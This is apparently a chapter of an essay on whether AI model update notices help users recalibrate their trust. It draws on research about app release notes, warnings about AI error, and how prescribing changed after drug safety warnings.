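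The warning that worked best was one people saw once, at the start of a task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to sort 60 images of invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong about 10 images, all showing the same mix of cells. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure.

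In the first half of the difficult samples, the groups made similar numbers of errors. In the second half, the students who had seen no accuracy figure followed the AI's wrong advice more often, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed as cautious as before and made significantly fewer errors. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment, so a warning does not need to include a number to work. Both messages were new to the students and concerned a task they were about to do. But the whole task took place in one sitting, and nobody knows whether the students' caution would have lasted through a month of ordinary use.

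### Does a new look give people a reason to read?

A new design attracts attention to an update notice without giving users a reason to read it, which is an objection to changing the notice's colours every month in response to the app-store result. If a bright red box jiggles onto the screen with the text "a smoother experience", users will look at it, find nothing they can use, and learn that red boxes are no more useful than grey ones.

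The experiments support much of this objection. Varying the design worked in the app store because the students already knew which four permissions to look for and what to do about them, whereas readers of an update notice don't know beforehand what might have got worse. Even with that preparation, refusals in the varied group fell from 87% to 76%. Elangovan and colleagues show that specific warnings can leave behaviour almost unchanged, even among people paid to rate them.

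Even a good message can't help people who don't look at it. The instruction in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialog box was short, clear and worth following, but most people shown the plain design missed it.

A provider that sends notices rarely can also use designs that slow users down more. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that the mouse-sweep design still added three to four seconds per box once people had learned it, which would be maddening in a warning that appears five times a day. At two notices a month, the delay would add up to about a minute and a half per user per year. Irritation would be a bigger problem than the lost time if most of the notices people had to stop for contained nothing they needed.

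A provider could avoid the objection by using a striking design only when an update has made something less reliable. In the app store the design changed at random, so students could learn nothing about the danger from it. If a particular colour and layout always meant "check these answers more carefully than before", the design would give users a reason to read the warning. This would work only as long as the provider never used the design to advertise a new feature.

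## Whether people read and understand release notes

The fifth premise is that a user who notices an update message also understands it. To do so, she has to read it and work out what it means for her own questions. Surveys make this understanding seem more common than it is, because they usually measure whether users notice updates or read the notes, not whether they understand them.

Suppose that the office worker's provider publishes an unusually good note: "More accurate on tax dates, less accurate on spreadsheet formulas." A researcher could then find out four different things about her:

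| Level | What the researcher would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Awareness | She knows that the provider has updated the assistant |
| Opening | She opened the note and read it |
| Comprehension | She can explain in her own words what got better and what got worse |
| Prediction | Given a new formula question and a new date question, she can say which answer is more likely to be wrong |

Only the last of these lets her know which answers to check. Predicting a change's effects is harder than understanding the note, because the note describes the change in general terms and users meet it in particular cases. A ChatGPT user who read in August 2026 that answers would be more focused could have understood this fully and still not have predicted that an answer about a bike ride would leave out a warning about rip currents.

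### Noticing an update

For *Release Practices for Mobile Apps*, Nayebi, Adams and Ruhe (2016) surveyed 654 app users recruited through social media advertisements and Mechanical Turk. Of these users, 96.1% said they noticed updates to their apps, the highest figure in this literature.

This figure measures only whether people notice updates, which they can do from the badges and progress bars on their phones without opening a release note. Of the same respondents, 60.3% had hesitated to install an update at some point, but a missing description made up only 2.0% of the reasons they gave, compared with 13.3% for lack of storage space.

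Users are probably much less likely even to know that an AI model has been updated, because they have nothing to download. In the face-recognition experiment, people who weren't told about a swap detected it no better than chance.

Nayebi and colleagues also found that 44.9% of users always let their phones update apps automatically. These users don't have to decide whether to install each update, so they have less reason to read the release notes. Most chatbot users are in the same position because they can't decline a new model for long.

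### Opening the note

*An Empirical Study on Release Notes Patterns of Popular Apps*, by Yang, Hassan and colleagues, cites a poll in which 311 of 372 Reddit users (83.6%) said they read release notes. People who answer such a poll are probably more interested in release notes than most, and nobody checked whether they had opened any. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 320 people said they read notes to find out what had changed, nine more than said they read them at all.

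A survey of 300 Android users by Tian, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Supporting Privacy-Conscious App Update Decisions with User Reviews*, suggests less interest in learning about updates. Half of them updated at least some apps by hand, but only 29 said they did so to learn more about the update. Others did so to feel in control or because their phones had too little space.

Some people who want to read release notes can't find them. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) analysed 909 reports of problems with release notes on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. About 18% of the problems were about access, such as dead links, notes in obscure places, or no notification that a note existed. Programmers have more practice at finding release notes than most ChatGPT users, who would have to check two help pages to see every model change.

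### What a diligent reader would find

Yang and colleagues also surveyed 102 developers and other app staff, 11% of those they had contacted. Of these respondents, 90% agreed that it is useful to notify users about updates. This result shows what people who send release notes believe, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the notes.

In their main study, Yang and colleagues examined the notes themselves. They collected 69,851 releases of 2,232 popular free apps in Google Play, the Android app store, between April 2016 and April 2019. After removing apps with too few notes or unusual version numbers, they had 58,069 releases of 1,712 apps. They grouped the apps by the length of their notes and by how much the wording differed from the app's earlier notes, then looked at how each group's ratings compared with those of the other apps:

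| Pattern of notes | Apps | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short, seldom changed | 439 | Lower |
| Short, regularly changed | 111 | Lower |
| Short, changed mainly at major releases | 157 | Lower |
| Long, seldom changed | 572 | Higher |
| Long, regularly changed | 145 | Higher |
| Long, changed mainly at major releases | 288 | Higher |

In 59% of the apps, developers mostly reused their old notes. The clothing shop Old Navy described five versions of its app with the same words, "GUI enhancements and minor fixes". The makers of a New York subway map app called it "All new!" in three releases. Users who skip notes like these miss nothing useful, and they may then skip better notes in other products.

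Yang and colleagues favour long, regularly updated notes because apps that had them also had high and rising ratings. But the table gives little reason to think the information in the notes pleased users. Apps with long notes had higher ratings even when the text rarely changed, and apps with short notes had lower ratings even when the notes were rewritten for each release. Companies with plenty of staff may build better apps and also have time to write longer notes.

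The researchers also found that 94% of apps that switched from short, repeated release notes to long, fresh ones had a higher average rating afterwards. In one of their examples, Airbnb's rating rose from 4.30 to 4.33 after the company replaced "Bug fixes and performance improvements" with a longer text. But that text announced a redesign that combined homes, experiences and places in one app, so users may have been rating the redesign.

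A fresh and detailed note can still be incomplete. Dominguez Alvarez, Toniuc and Gorla (2022, *ReChan*) built a program that compares the kinds of changes described in an Android app's release note with the kinds found in its code and reports mismatches. They ran it on 12,706 apps and found that developers tended to report bug fixes and new features correctly but left out changes to the permissions an app requests, its screen design and its other content.

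The researchers report that ReChan was 84.9% accurate on three apps whose changes they had checked by hand. This figure is the program's accuracy, not the share of release notes that are accurate. Neither their abstract nor *Do the descriptions of app updates match the actual changes?* (2022), a summary by IMDEA Software, the institute where some of them work, gives an overall rate of mismatches between notes and changes.

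Notes for programmers have similar gaps. Wu and colleagues found that their writers are more likely to leave out information, especially about changes that break existing code, than to include something false. *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes* (Nath and Roy, 2022) cites an earlier count in which 90% of release notes listed fixed bugs and only 6% listed known issues.

Because of omissions like these, even someone who fully understands a release note can't always predict what an app will do. If the developer didn't mention a new camera permission, that reader will still expect the app not to use the camera.

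### Fake notices for real apps

Tian and colleagues recorded what people did with an update notice on their own phones. They told participants that they were studying how much battery power the game Candy Crush Saga used, and asked them to install a monitoring app. About twelve hours later, the app displayed an imitation of Google Play's update notice for either Candy Crush or Google Maps.

Half of the notices listed a new permission, such as access to the camera, in Google's usual format. The other half showed a user's negative review about the same access. Participants could accept the update, refuse it, or put off the decision twice. Ninety-six people finished the study, with 22 to 25 in each of the four groups.

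| Share who refused the update | Permission list | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush Saga | 37.5% | 63% |
| Google Maps | 15.4% | 31.6% |
| Both apps | 26.5% | 47.3% |

The reviews changed decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that they improved understanding. Unlike a permission list, a review explains the change in everyday language and shows that somebody disliked it. Twelve participants said the review had helped them spot the privacy problem, which suggests better understanding. But seven said they just didn't want something that other people had disliked, and they could have made that choice without knowing what the update did. A neutral sentence such as "this version can take pictures" would have separated the two effects, but no group saw one.

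People also spent longer on the reviews. For Candy Crush, the median time on the notice was 13 seconds with a review and 5 seconds with a permission list. But Tian and colleagues had usable times from only 27 people in the whole study, and a review takes longer to read anyway.

The clearest evidence about comprehension comes from one participant who saw the camera permission in the list, thought the update was removing it, and approved. In a survey, this person would have counted as someone who notices updates and reads the notices, despite having understood the opposite of what this one meant.

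Given the effect of the reviews, people would probably pay attention to users' comments if an AI provider included them in its update notices. But users often identify the wrong cause when an assistant changes, as they did with Claude Code and Codex, so a popular comment could spread a false explanation faster than a dull official note would spread the true one. A general sense of alarm would also be of little use to chatbot users, who, unlike the experiment's participants, usually can't refuse an update.

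None of the researchers discussed here gave people a release note and then tested what they understood or asked them to predict what the product would do. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for or against the fifth premise as it applies to release notes.

### Writers and readers who want different things

Comprehension also depends on whether a note covers what its reader wants to know. For *An Empirical Study of Release Note Production and Usage in Practice* (2020), Bi, Xia and colleagues examined 32,425 notes from 1,000 GitHub projects, interviewed 15 professionals and surveyed 314 more. Most people who write notes considered it important to document non-functional requirements, such as speed, security and reliability, while readers mainly wanted good descriptions of new features.

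Users of an AI model most need to know how reliable it is, but people have learned from other software to look for features in release notes. If they read chatbot release notes the same way, a provider could satisfy them with a list of new tools and still leave them badly informed about the model's answers.

Readers also want different things from release notes. Nath and Roy surveyed 32 software professionals in five roles and found that developers and testers wanted to see bug fixes in general, while project managers and clients cared only about the major ones. Clients also wanted to know about security and performance, and people who build other products on the software wanted details of changes to its code. The groups are tiny, but the differences are plausible.

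One solution is to generate notes automatically for different readers. *ReChan* compares an existing note with the code, while other tools write the note from the code. *Automatic Generation of Release Notes* (Moreno, Bavota and colleagues, 2014) describes one such tool, ARENA, which summarises changes in the source code and adds information from the project's records. *SmartNote* (Daneshyan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same job. It reads the code changes and programmers' descriptions of them, groups the changes, scores them by importance and drops the minor ones. It adjusts the content and style to the type of project and the size of the release, so it tailors notes to a kind of audience rather than individual readers.

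Daneshyan and colleagues compared SmartNote's release notes for 23 projects with those from two other tools and the projects' original notes. More than 80% of evaluators agreed that SmartNote's were the best for completeness, clarity and organisation. But a clarity rating is an opinion about the text and doesn't show that the reader understood it. The participant who misread the camera permission might well have rated that notice as clear.

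A tool of this kind would have little information to use after an AI model is retrained. SmartNote builds on the sentence or two that programmers usually write to describe each change to their code. Retraining changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody describes the individual changes. To generate a note for the office worker, a tool would need separate test results for formulas and dates, and a record of what she usually asks.

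### A moved button and a changed tendency

Most changes in ordinary software are easy to describe. A note such as "The search button is now at the bottom of the screen" is true for every user every time, and users can check it by looking. An updated model mostly differs in how often it does something, so a true statement about the change can look false to an individual user.

Suppose an assistant used to open 40% of its answers by praising the question, and an update reduces this to 25%. The provider truthfully announces that the assistant now gives less praise. A user who compares ten old answers with ten new ones has a 31% chance of finding at least as much praise in the new ones. She would need about 150 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

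Some wordings still give readers more to go on than others. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o in a single post on Twitter, which Willison (2025) found a frustrating way to learn about a significant upgrade. The next table sets three of its claims beside the removal of canvas in May 2026:

| OpenAI's wording | What a reader could predict | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas "will no longer be available" | The workspace is gone | Look once |
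| "Fewer emojis" | Less of something countable | Count over many answers |
| Better at "prompts containing multiple requests" | Which of her requests should go better | Try many of them and check every part |
| "Improved intuition and creativity" | Almost nothing | Agree on a definition first |

The phrase "more measured and grounded in tone", from OpenAI's entry of 10 February 2026 on GPT-5.2 Instant, is closest to the last row. A woman who regularly asks ChatGPT about her plan to leave her job and open a bakery might read it and expect the same advice with fewer exclamation marks, or more cautious advice that says more about rent and savings. If she works with AI, she might even expect fewer invented facts, because engineers call an answer grounded when it is based on documents or search results.

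These readings call for different behaviour. If only the wording is calmer, she has no reason to check anything differently. If the advice itself has become more cautious, she should remember this when she compares it with the assistant's advice from January. The third reading would lead her to check facts less often, which would be a mistake if only the tone had changed. The words "in tone" favour the first reading, but they are easy to miss.

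OpenAI added that the new tone would be "more contextually appropriate to the conversation". This makes the change even harder to predict, since a reader would have to guess which conversations OpenAI thinks call for a measured reply. OpenAI also promises in the same entry that the model will more reliably put the most important information first when answering advice and how-to questions. This is more useful because a reader then knows which questions the change affects and where in the answer to look for it.

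Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave a reason for vague release notes in an August 2024 comment reproduced by Willison (2024). He wrote that the company had long wanted to describe how each model differs but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story". He said that training a model can be more like discovery than invention, and that the developers often don't know exactly what will come out. A precise but wrong description could do more harm than a vague one, because users would act on it.

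A company can report what it measured without explaining everything that changed. In *Introducing GPT-5*, for example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, on requests typical of ChatGPT use and with web search switched on. Readers can learn the direction of the change, its relative size and the test conditions from this sentence, though not GPT-4o's error rate.

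## What happens when a label changes

The sixth premise is that a user who reads and understands an update notice will act on it, though she could carry on as before. Medicine offers unusually large-scale evidence on this, because insurers, pharmacies and health services record what doctors prescribe before and after a drug gets a new safety warning. The records cover real prescribing decisions, often for hundreds of thousands of patients.

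In the United States, the strongest warning that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds to a drug's label (the official information that comes with the drug) is the boxed warning. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings and cited evidence that doctors often fail to follow these warnings. European regulators rely heavily on letters to doctors and pharmacists.

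### Separating a warning from the trend

Comparing a drug's use before and after a warning can mislead, because its use may already have been rising or falling. Researchers therefore often use a method called an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the figures from before the warning and extend it to estimate what would have happened without one. Then they measure how far use jumped when the warning came out and how much the slope changed afterwards:

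Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome, such as the share of patients taking the drug. T is the time since the study began, T₀ is the time of the warning, and X is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the warning, β₂ is the jump at the warning, and β₃ is the change in slope. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) gives the last term as β₃TX. In that version, β₂ equals the jump only if T is counted from the warning.

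*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) shows why the trend matters. It covers people aged 65 and over with dementia at 87 Scottish general practices. In March 2004 the UK regulator sent every prescriber an urgent letter about the risk of stroke from two antipsychotic drugs. The study's model estimates that 13.9% of patients were taking an antipsychotic at the start of 2001, and that the share rose by 0.61 percentage points a quarter until the letter. It dropped by 5.94 points right after the letter, then rose by only 0.07 points a quarter.

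On these figures, the average share was about 17.5% in the 13 quarters before the letter and 16.3% in the 13 quarters after it. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a fall of only about 1.2 percentage points, because it does not account for the rise that the letter interrupted.

The method can't rule out another cause that began at the same time as the warning. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that the warning didn't affect, or checking whether removing the warning reverses the effect.

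### Montelukast and the patients already taking it

Montelukast is an asthma drug that patients take by mouth. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects, including depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, although studies had produced conflicting evidence on whether the drug caused them.

In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) measured the response in US commercial insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022. For each month, they selected people over the age of six with an asthma diagnosis who had used an inhaled asthma drug in the past year. The reported group sizes ranged from about 594,000 to 748,000 patients. A patient counted as a user if a filled prescription covered part of the month, and as a new user if that prescription was their first for montelukast or a similar drug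 in at least a year.

| | Before the warning | Right after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users per 1,000 non-users each month | 5.8 | Down by 1.7 | Stayed at the lower level |
| All users per 1,000 patients | 160.0 | No clear change | Fell by about 0.7 a month, to 151.7 in December 2022 |

New use fell by nearly 30% at once, but the researchers estimated that total use had fallen by only about 5% after two years. The 5% matches a comparison with the level at the start of the study. Before the warning, total use had been rising slowly, by about 0.2 users per 1,000 a month, though this could have been chance. Total use at the end of 2022 was about 12% below the level it would have reached if that rise had continued.

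Even this decline could have happened without the warning causing any established patient to stop. About 840 of every 1,000 patients were not taking montelukast at first, so 1.7 fewer new users per 1,000 non-users means roughly 1.4 fewer per 1,000 patients each month. The slope of total use changed by only 0.9 a month, so the drop in new users could account for all of that change if existing users kept stopping at their usual rate.

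The warning also came out the same month as the first pandemic restrictions, when many people could not easily see a doctor. So Shanmugam and colleagues compared montelukast with other non-inhaled asthma drugs that had no major safety change in those years. Use of those drugs kept growing after March 2020, and montelukast's trend fell by 0.9 users per 1,000 a month relative to theirs. The results were similar when they left out March and April 2020, and when they left out the two comparison drugs that work most like montelukast.

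This is good evidence that the pandemic did not cause the slow decline in total use. It is weaker evidence about the sudden drop in new use, because the article's comparison covers total use, and a closed clinic is a bigger obstacle to starting a drug than to renewing it. But new use remained low until the end of 2022, which is hard to explain by the restrictions of 2020 alone.

The researchers offer several reasons why established patients kept taking montelukast. The patients and their doctors may not have known about the warning. Patients who had taken the drug without psychiatric problems may have decided that its benefits still outweighed the risk. Doctors also often prescribe it after other treatments have failed, so some patients had few alternatives.

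The same split appeared after European regulators warned in June 2013 that the painkiller diclofenac raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* (Morales, Morant and colleagues, 2020) found an immediate fall in new prescriptions in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, but no clear change in Denmark. The warning did not lead more existing patients to stop taking the drug in any of the four countries.

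Patients already taking a drug do sometimes stop after a warning that asks doctors to review them. The Scottish letter of 2004 told doctors to review everyone with dementia who was already taking one of the newer antipsychotics, and afterwards more patients stopped and fewer started. In 2009 the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics in a bulletin with limited circulation, which advised careful prescribing but did not ask for a review. The share of patients taking an antipsychotic did not drop immediately, and patients stopped at the same rate as before. But fewer started, and the share fell from 18.4% to 13.5% in two years. The two warnings also differed in urgency and reach, so Guthrie and colleagues can't show that the request for a review explains the different results.

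These results are discouraging for AI update notices, which are mainly meant for established users. If the office worker reacts like the montelukast patients, the notice will mostly influence newcomers, who don't need it.

She would also have less reason to carry on than those patients did. A new drug label changes what people know about a pill, but the pill stays the same, so two years without side effects are still useful evidence. A model update changes the product itself, and her year of correct formulas came from a version she no longer uses. A notice could state this directly: "Your past experience with formulas may not apply to this version."

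### Switching to the nearest substitute

People who do act on a warning have to do something else, which may not be better. *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* (Georgi, Tesch and colleagues, 2020) examined three letters to German doctors about two antibiotics from the same family, moxifloxacin and levofloxacin. The study analysed 184,134 first prescriptions for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis in Saxony.

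The first letter, in February 2008, warned of severe liver and skin reactions to moxifloxacin. Moxifloxacin's share of prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 28.8% in 2006 and 2007 to 12.6% in 2009 and 2010, while levofloxacin's rose from 10.7% to 16.2%. Another antibiotic, cefuroxime, more than doubled its share after the first letter. In September 2012 levofloxacin got its own letter, which limited its use for the same three infections, and its share then fell too. Some doctors had therefore moved patients from one drug to a close relative that later needed similar restrictions.

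Only the second letter about moxifloxacin, in January 2009, told German doctors to reserve the drug for patients who couldn't use other antibiotics, yet it had no detectable effect. Georgi and colleagues suspect that it came too soon after the first and contained little new information about side effects. But European regulators had already announced the restriction in July 2008, and the "after" period for the first letter began in the same month as the second letter, so the two letters' effects are hard to separate completely.

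None of the letters named an alternative drug, and the researchers recommend that every safety warning name one. This advice also suits AI notices, because a user who learns that her assistant has become worse at spreadsheet formulas may switch to another chatbot that is no better at them. The notice could give her a safer alternative, such as testing the formula on a row where she knows the answer.

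### The size of an ordinary response

Researchers tend to study dramatic cases, so published studies can make warnings look more powerful than they usually are. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, reduced this problem by choosing warnings according to fixed criteria. They screened 128 warnings from 2009 to 2015 and kept 24, from the US, the UK, Canada and Denmark. They compared drug use after each warning with use in a country that had not issued the same warning at the time or, if that wasn't possible, with use in an earlier period.

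After the 20 warnings that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.83% relative to the comparison. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73% to 10.93%, so the true average drop could be very small. The four warnings about doses had no clear effect.

Morrow and colleagues excluded warnings that coincided with another major intervention within six months, so their average is a reasonable guide to the effect of a warning on its own. But they counted all prescriptions over 11 months, and the montelukast study shows that total use can stay almost flat in the first year even when new use drops sharply.

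The response to a new warning can be small. In September 2015, English doctors received a letter telling them not to give mirabegron, a drug for an overactive bladder, to patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure. Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, followed 7,408 practices, nearly every one in the country. Mirabegron's share of bladder prescriptions had been growing by 0.294 percentage points a month. The share did not drop after the letter, but its monthly growth slowed by 0.036 points, or about an eighth.

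Practices varied very widely in how much mirabegron they prescribed, and the letter did not bring them closer together. Prescribing fell immediately after the letter in 133 practices and rose immediately in 142, which looks more like chance than a response to the letter. Practices with more patients and those in poorer areas were less likely to cut back.

The small response may still have been appropriate. The letter ruled the drug out only for patients with very high blood pressure, and Moriarty and colleagues had no data on individual patients. Every doctor could have stopped prescribing the drug to those patients without changing total use much. Usage figures for an AI assistant would have the same weakness, because the number of formulas a user requests does not show how many she checks.

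The studies disagree on whether explicit instructions help. Morrow and colleagues cite a review of UK warnings in which prescribing changed by 34% after doctors were told to restrict a drug's use, but by only 11% after messages that made them aware of a risk. In their own data, they found no significant difference between warnings with and without prescribing advice, but they had only 20 warnings split into two groups and could easily have missed one.

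The kind of instruction probably matters too. According to Guthrie and colleagues, an earlier review of American drug warnings found that advice to monitor patients more closely had little impact, while advice to avoid a drug in certain groups often reduced its use. If AI users respond as doctors did, "don't use this version for payroll formulas" would change their behaviour more than "check these answers more carefully", but they would also lose the formulas the model gets right.

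Sometimes information was not enough. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl*, a study of a strong opioid in the Spanish province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, found a limited effect in the year after the first alert. It found an immediate and substantial effect only when the authorities brought in stricter measures, in April 2019 and July 2021. An AI provider can also do more than post a notice, such as sending the affected questions to the old model until it has fixed the new one.

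### Warnings meant for only some people

The seventh premise is that people adjust on the right tasks, and a pair of drug warnings comes close to testing this. In July 2011, regulators in Australia and the UK warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might increase the risk of bladder cancer. The Australian warning noted that most bladder cancers occur in men. The UK warning recommended particular care with elderly patients.

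Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, checked whether use fell most in the groups that each warning had singled out:

| | Group singled out | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Men: down 18% | Women: down 16% |
| United Kingdom | 65 and over: down 23% | Under 65: down 26% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Doctors seem to have taken in the general message that pioglitazone was risky, but not who was most at risk. The warnings may not be the only cause, because the FDA had raised the same concern in 2010 and newer diabetes drugs were becoming popular.

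Kemp-Casey and colleagues point out that neither regulator put the detail in the part of the warning that told doctors what to do. The Australian regulator mentioned men only as background, so a better layout might have worked. But this result suggests that if an AI provider reported in passing that a generally better model had become worse at physics, many readers would remember only whether the news was good or bad.

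### When people react too strongly

Over-correction means cutting back by more than the risk justifies. The clearest candidate is varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The FDA reported concerns about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in November 2007, issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in such effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

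Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, counted varenicline users in the health service for US military veterans. The number fell by 68.7% within a year, from 32,581 in the first quarter of 2008 to 10,182. Most of the decline therefore came before the boxed warning, after which the number fell a further 18.5% over 12 months. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38.0% in the year after the advisory.

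The gap between 68.7% and 38.0% shows how much other factors can add to the effect of a warning. Newspaper reports had accused the veterans' service of experimenting on its patients, and Congress held a hearing in 2008. The service repeated the FDA's warnings and began to require an assessment of suicide risk before treatment. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effect of these measures from that of the FDA's messages.

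The number of veterans taking varenicline fell by about 22,400, while the number using nicotine replacement rose by about 17,900. Many smokers evidently got another treatment, but it was less effective on average. The researchers estimate that about 20,500 veterans failed to quit as a result and that this could have led to 454 deaths. They acknowledge that the number of deaths may seem speculative. They assumed, for example, that varenicline use would have stayed at its 2008 rate until 2016.

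Doctors' caution in 2008 may have been reasonable, since they did not have the 2016 trial. The slow recovery in prescribing is harder to defend. Two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, the number of veterans taking varenicline was still 58% of its peak, although Medicaid prescriptions had passed their old high. An AI provider that announces a fault and repairs it three weeks later could have the same trouble winning users back, particularly if fewer people hear about the repair than heard about the fault.

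Warnings about antidepressants for young people raise a similar concern. The FDA announced in 2003 that the drugs might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients under 18, and later required a boxed warning. Desai and colleagues cite a fall in prescriptions for children and adolescents from 4.1 million in 2002 and 2003 to 2.8 million in 2006 and 2007. The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor young patients more closely. But Howell reports in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* that a 2024 systematic review linked the warnings to less mental health care and more drug poisonings and suicide deaths.

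Nobody knows how common over-correction is, because researchers seldom look for it. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions*, a review of 96 publications on drug-safety measures, found that only 23 had investigated unintended effects. Likewise, a provider that counted only how many people stopped relying on an assistant's formulas would miss any rise in under-reliance and would not know what those people used instead.

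### From doctors to chatbot users

Doctors have advantages that chatbot users lack. They are trained to weigh risks, and a letter about high blood pressure refers to something they can measure. A regulator also oversees the warning. In Germany, the drug company must inform doctors of important changes, but the regulator decides the form of the message. An AI provider usually decides for itself whether and how to tell users what a model now does worse, and it has a commercial reason to emphasize the improvements.

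Lay readers may change their minds about a drug's risk more easily than doctors do, without being any more likely to act. Embryotox is a German website with fact sheets on the safety of drugs in pregnancy and breastfeeding. *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care* reports a survey of 14,562 of its users, in which 70% of patients had changed their view of a drug's risk after reading a fact sheet, compared with 53% of physicians. But physicians were somewhat more likely than users in general to consider changing the treatment (28% against 22%). These people had looked up the information themselves, however, and most chatbot users would not look for a release note.

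An AI user can often act on a notice more easily than a doctor can. She can keep the assistant and test a few of its formulas, whereas a doctor may have to give up a treatment that works. But a wrong formula seldom seems as alarming as a stroke, so she may feel less need to act.

A rating on a consumer label means little to someone who doesn't know that the scale has changed. In 2021 the EU replaced the A+++ to D energy scale on fridges, washing machines and some other appliances with a stricter one from A to G, so a fridge could get a lower letter without using any more electricity. AI providers create a similar problem when they switch to a different benchmark or compare a new model with a different older one. A user can't tell from two scores on different scales whether her assistant has improved.

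Drug warnings are almost always meant to reduce use. An AI update can require users to rely on the model less for formulas and more for dates, and these studies offer little evidence that a message can produce both changes at once. The closest example of good news about a product people had learned to avoid is the removal of varenicline's warning, and the response among veterans was slow.

To measure the effect of its own notices, an AI provider would need a comparison group that got the new model without the notice. In the drug studies, a pill stays the same when its label changes, so a sudden drop in use can be attributed to the warning if nothing else happened at the time. An AI model usually changes at the same time as the notice. If people request fewer formulas the following week, they may have read the notice or just received some bad answers.

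## How trust moves after an update

The seventh premise in the case for telling users about an update is that they will adjust their trust by the right amount. Suppose a user has asked her assistant for 50 spreadsheet formulas and 45 of them worked, so she thinks the next one has a 90% chance of working. If an update then lowers the real success rate to 70%, the right adjustment is to lower her estimate for formulas by 20 points and leave her estimates for everything else unchanged.

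A user could revise her trust in the model because of her own results with it, a notice that it has changed, or a side-by-side demonstration of the old and new versions. Researchers have tested all three, but no experiment compares them cleanly.

### Fifty old tries against the new ones

If she learns only from results, and averages everything she has seen, her estimate is:

estimate = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + n)

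p is her old success rate (0.9), n is the number of formulas she has tried since the update, and c is how many of those worked. S is the number of tries her past experience counts for, which is 50 if she gives every old formula full weight. A notice gives her a reason to use a smaller S, because the old formulas came from a different version. The last column of the table assumes that after reading a notice, she counts her 50 old tries as 10.

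| Formulas tried since the update | Estimate if the past counts as 50 tries | Estimate if the past counts as 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 87% | 80% |
| 30 | 83% | 75% |
| 50 | 80% | 73% |
| 150 | 75% | 71% |

With the notice, she needs 30 more tries instead of 150 before her estimate falls to 75%, which is still five points too high. At ten formulas a month, that takes three months instead of fifteen. If her provider updated the model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it would release several more versions in those fifteen months.

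Averaging all past experience makes sense when a product stays the same. A user who can't detect a change, like the participants in Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, has no reason to discount her past. Discounting it would also make her estimate more sensitive to chance. If the update had not affected formulas and she then got two bad ones in a row by chance, her estimate would drop to 87% if she gave her past full weight, but to 75% if she counted it as only 10 tries. A provider that sent notices about trivial updates would make its users' beliefs less stable with no benefit.

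The table also assumes that she finds out whether each formula worked. If she pastes them in unchecked, she will miss some failures and leave them out of her count. For answers she ignores altogether, like the office worker's tax dates, n stays at zero.

### How far people move after each result

People may not average as neatly as the formula does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this with 240 American adults who worked with a simulated AI assistant on ten rounds each of three jobs: finding grammar mistakes, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right in 3 of the grammar rounds, 6 of the travel rounds and 9 of the picture rounds, and varied the order of the jobs between people.

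In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. This gives 7,200 ratings.

To judge whether people adjusted their trust enough, the researchers needed a value of S for each person. Before each job, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The closer the two replies, the more weight the person gives their existing belief. Someone at 90% whose past experience counts as 50 tries would fall to about 88% after one failure, while someone whose experience counts as 10 tries would fall to about 82%.

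Participants adjusted their trust in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as their own answers to hypothetical questions implied they should. Those questions were hard, and many people gave answers that made no sense as probabilities. Four other ways of handling those answers produced figures between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend on a single method.

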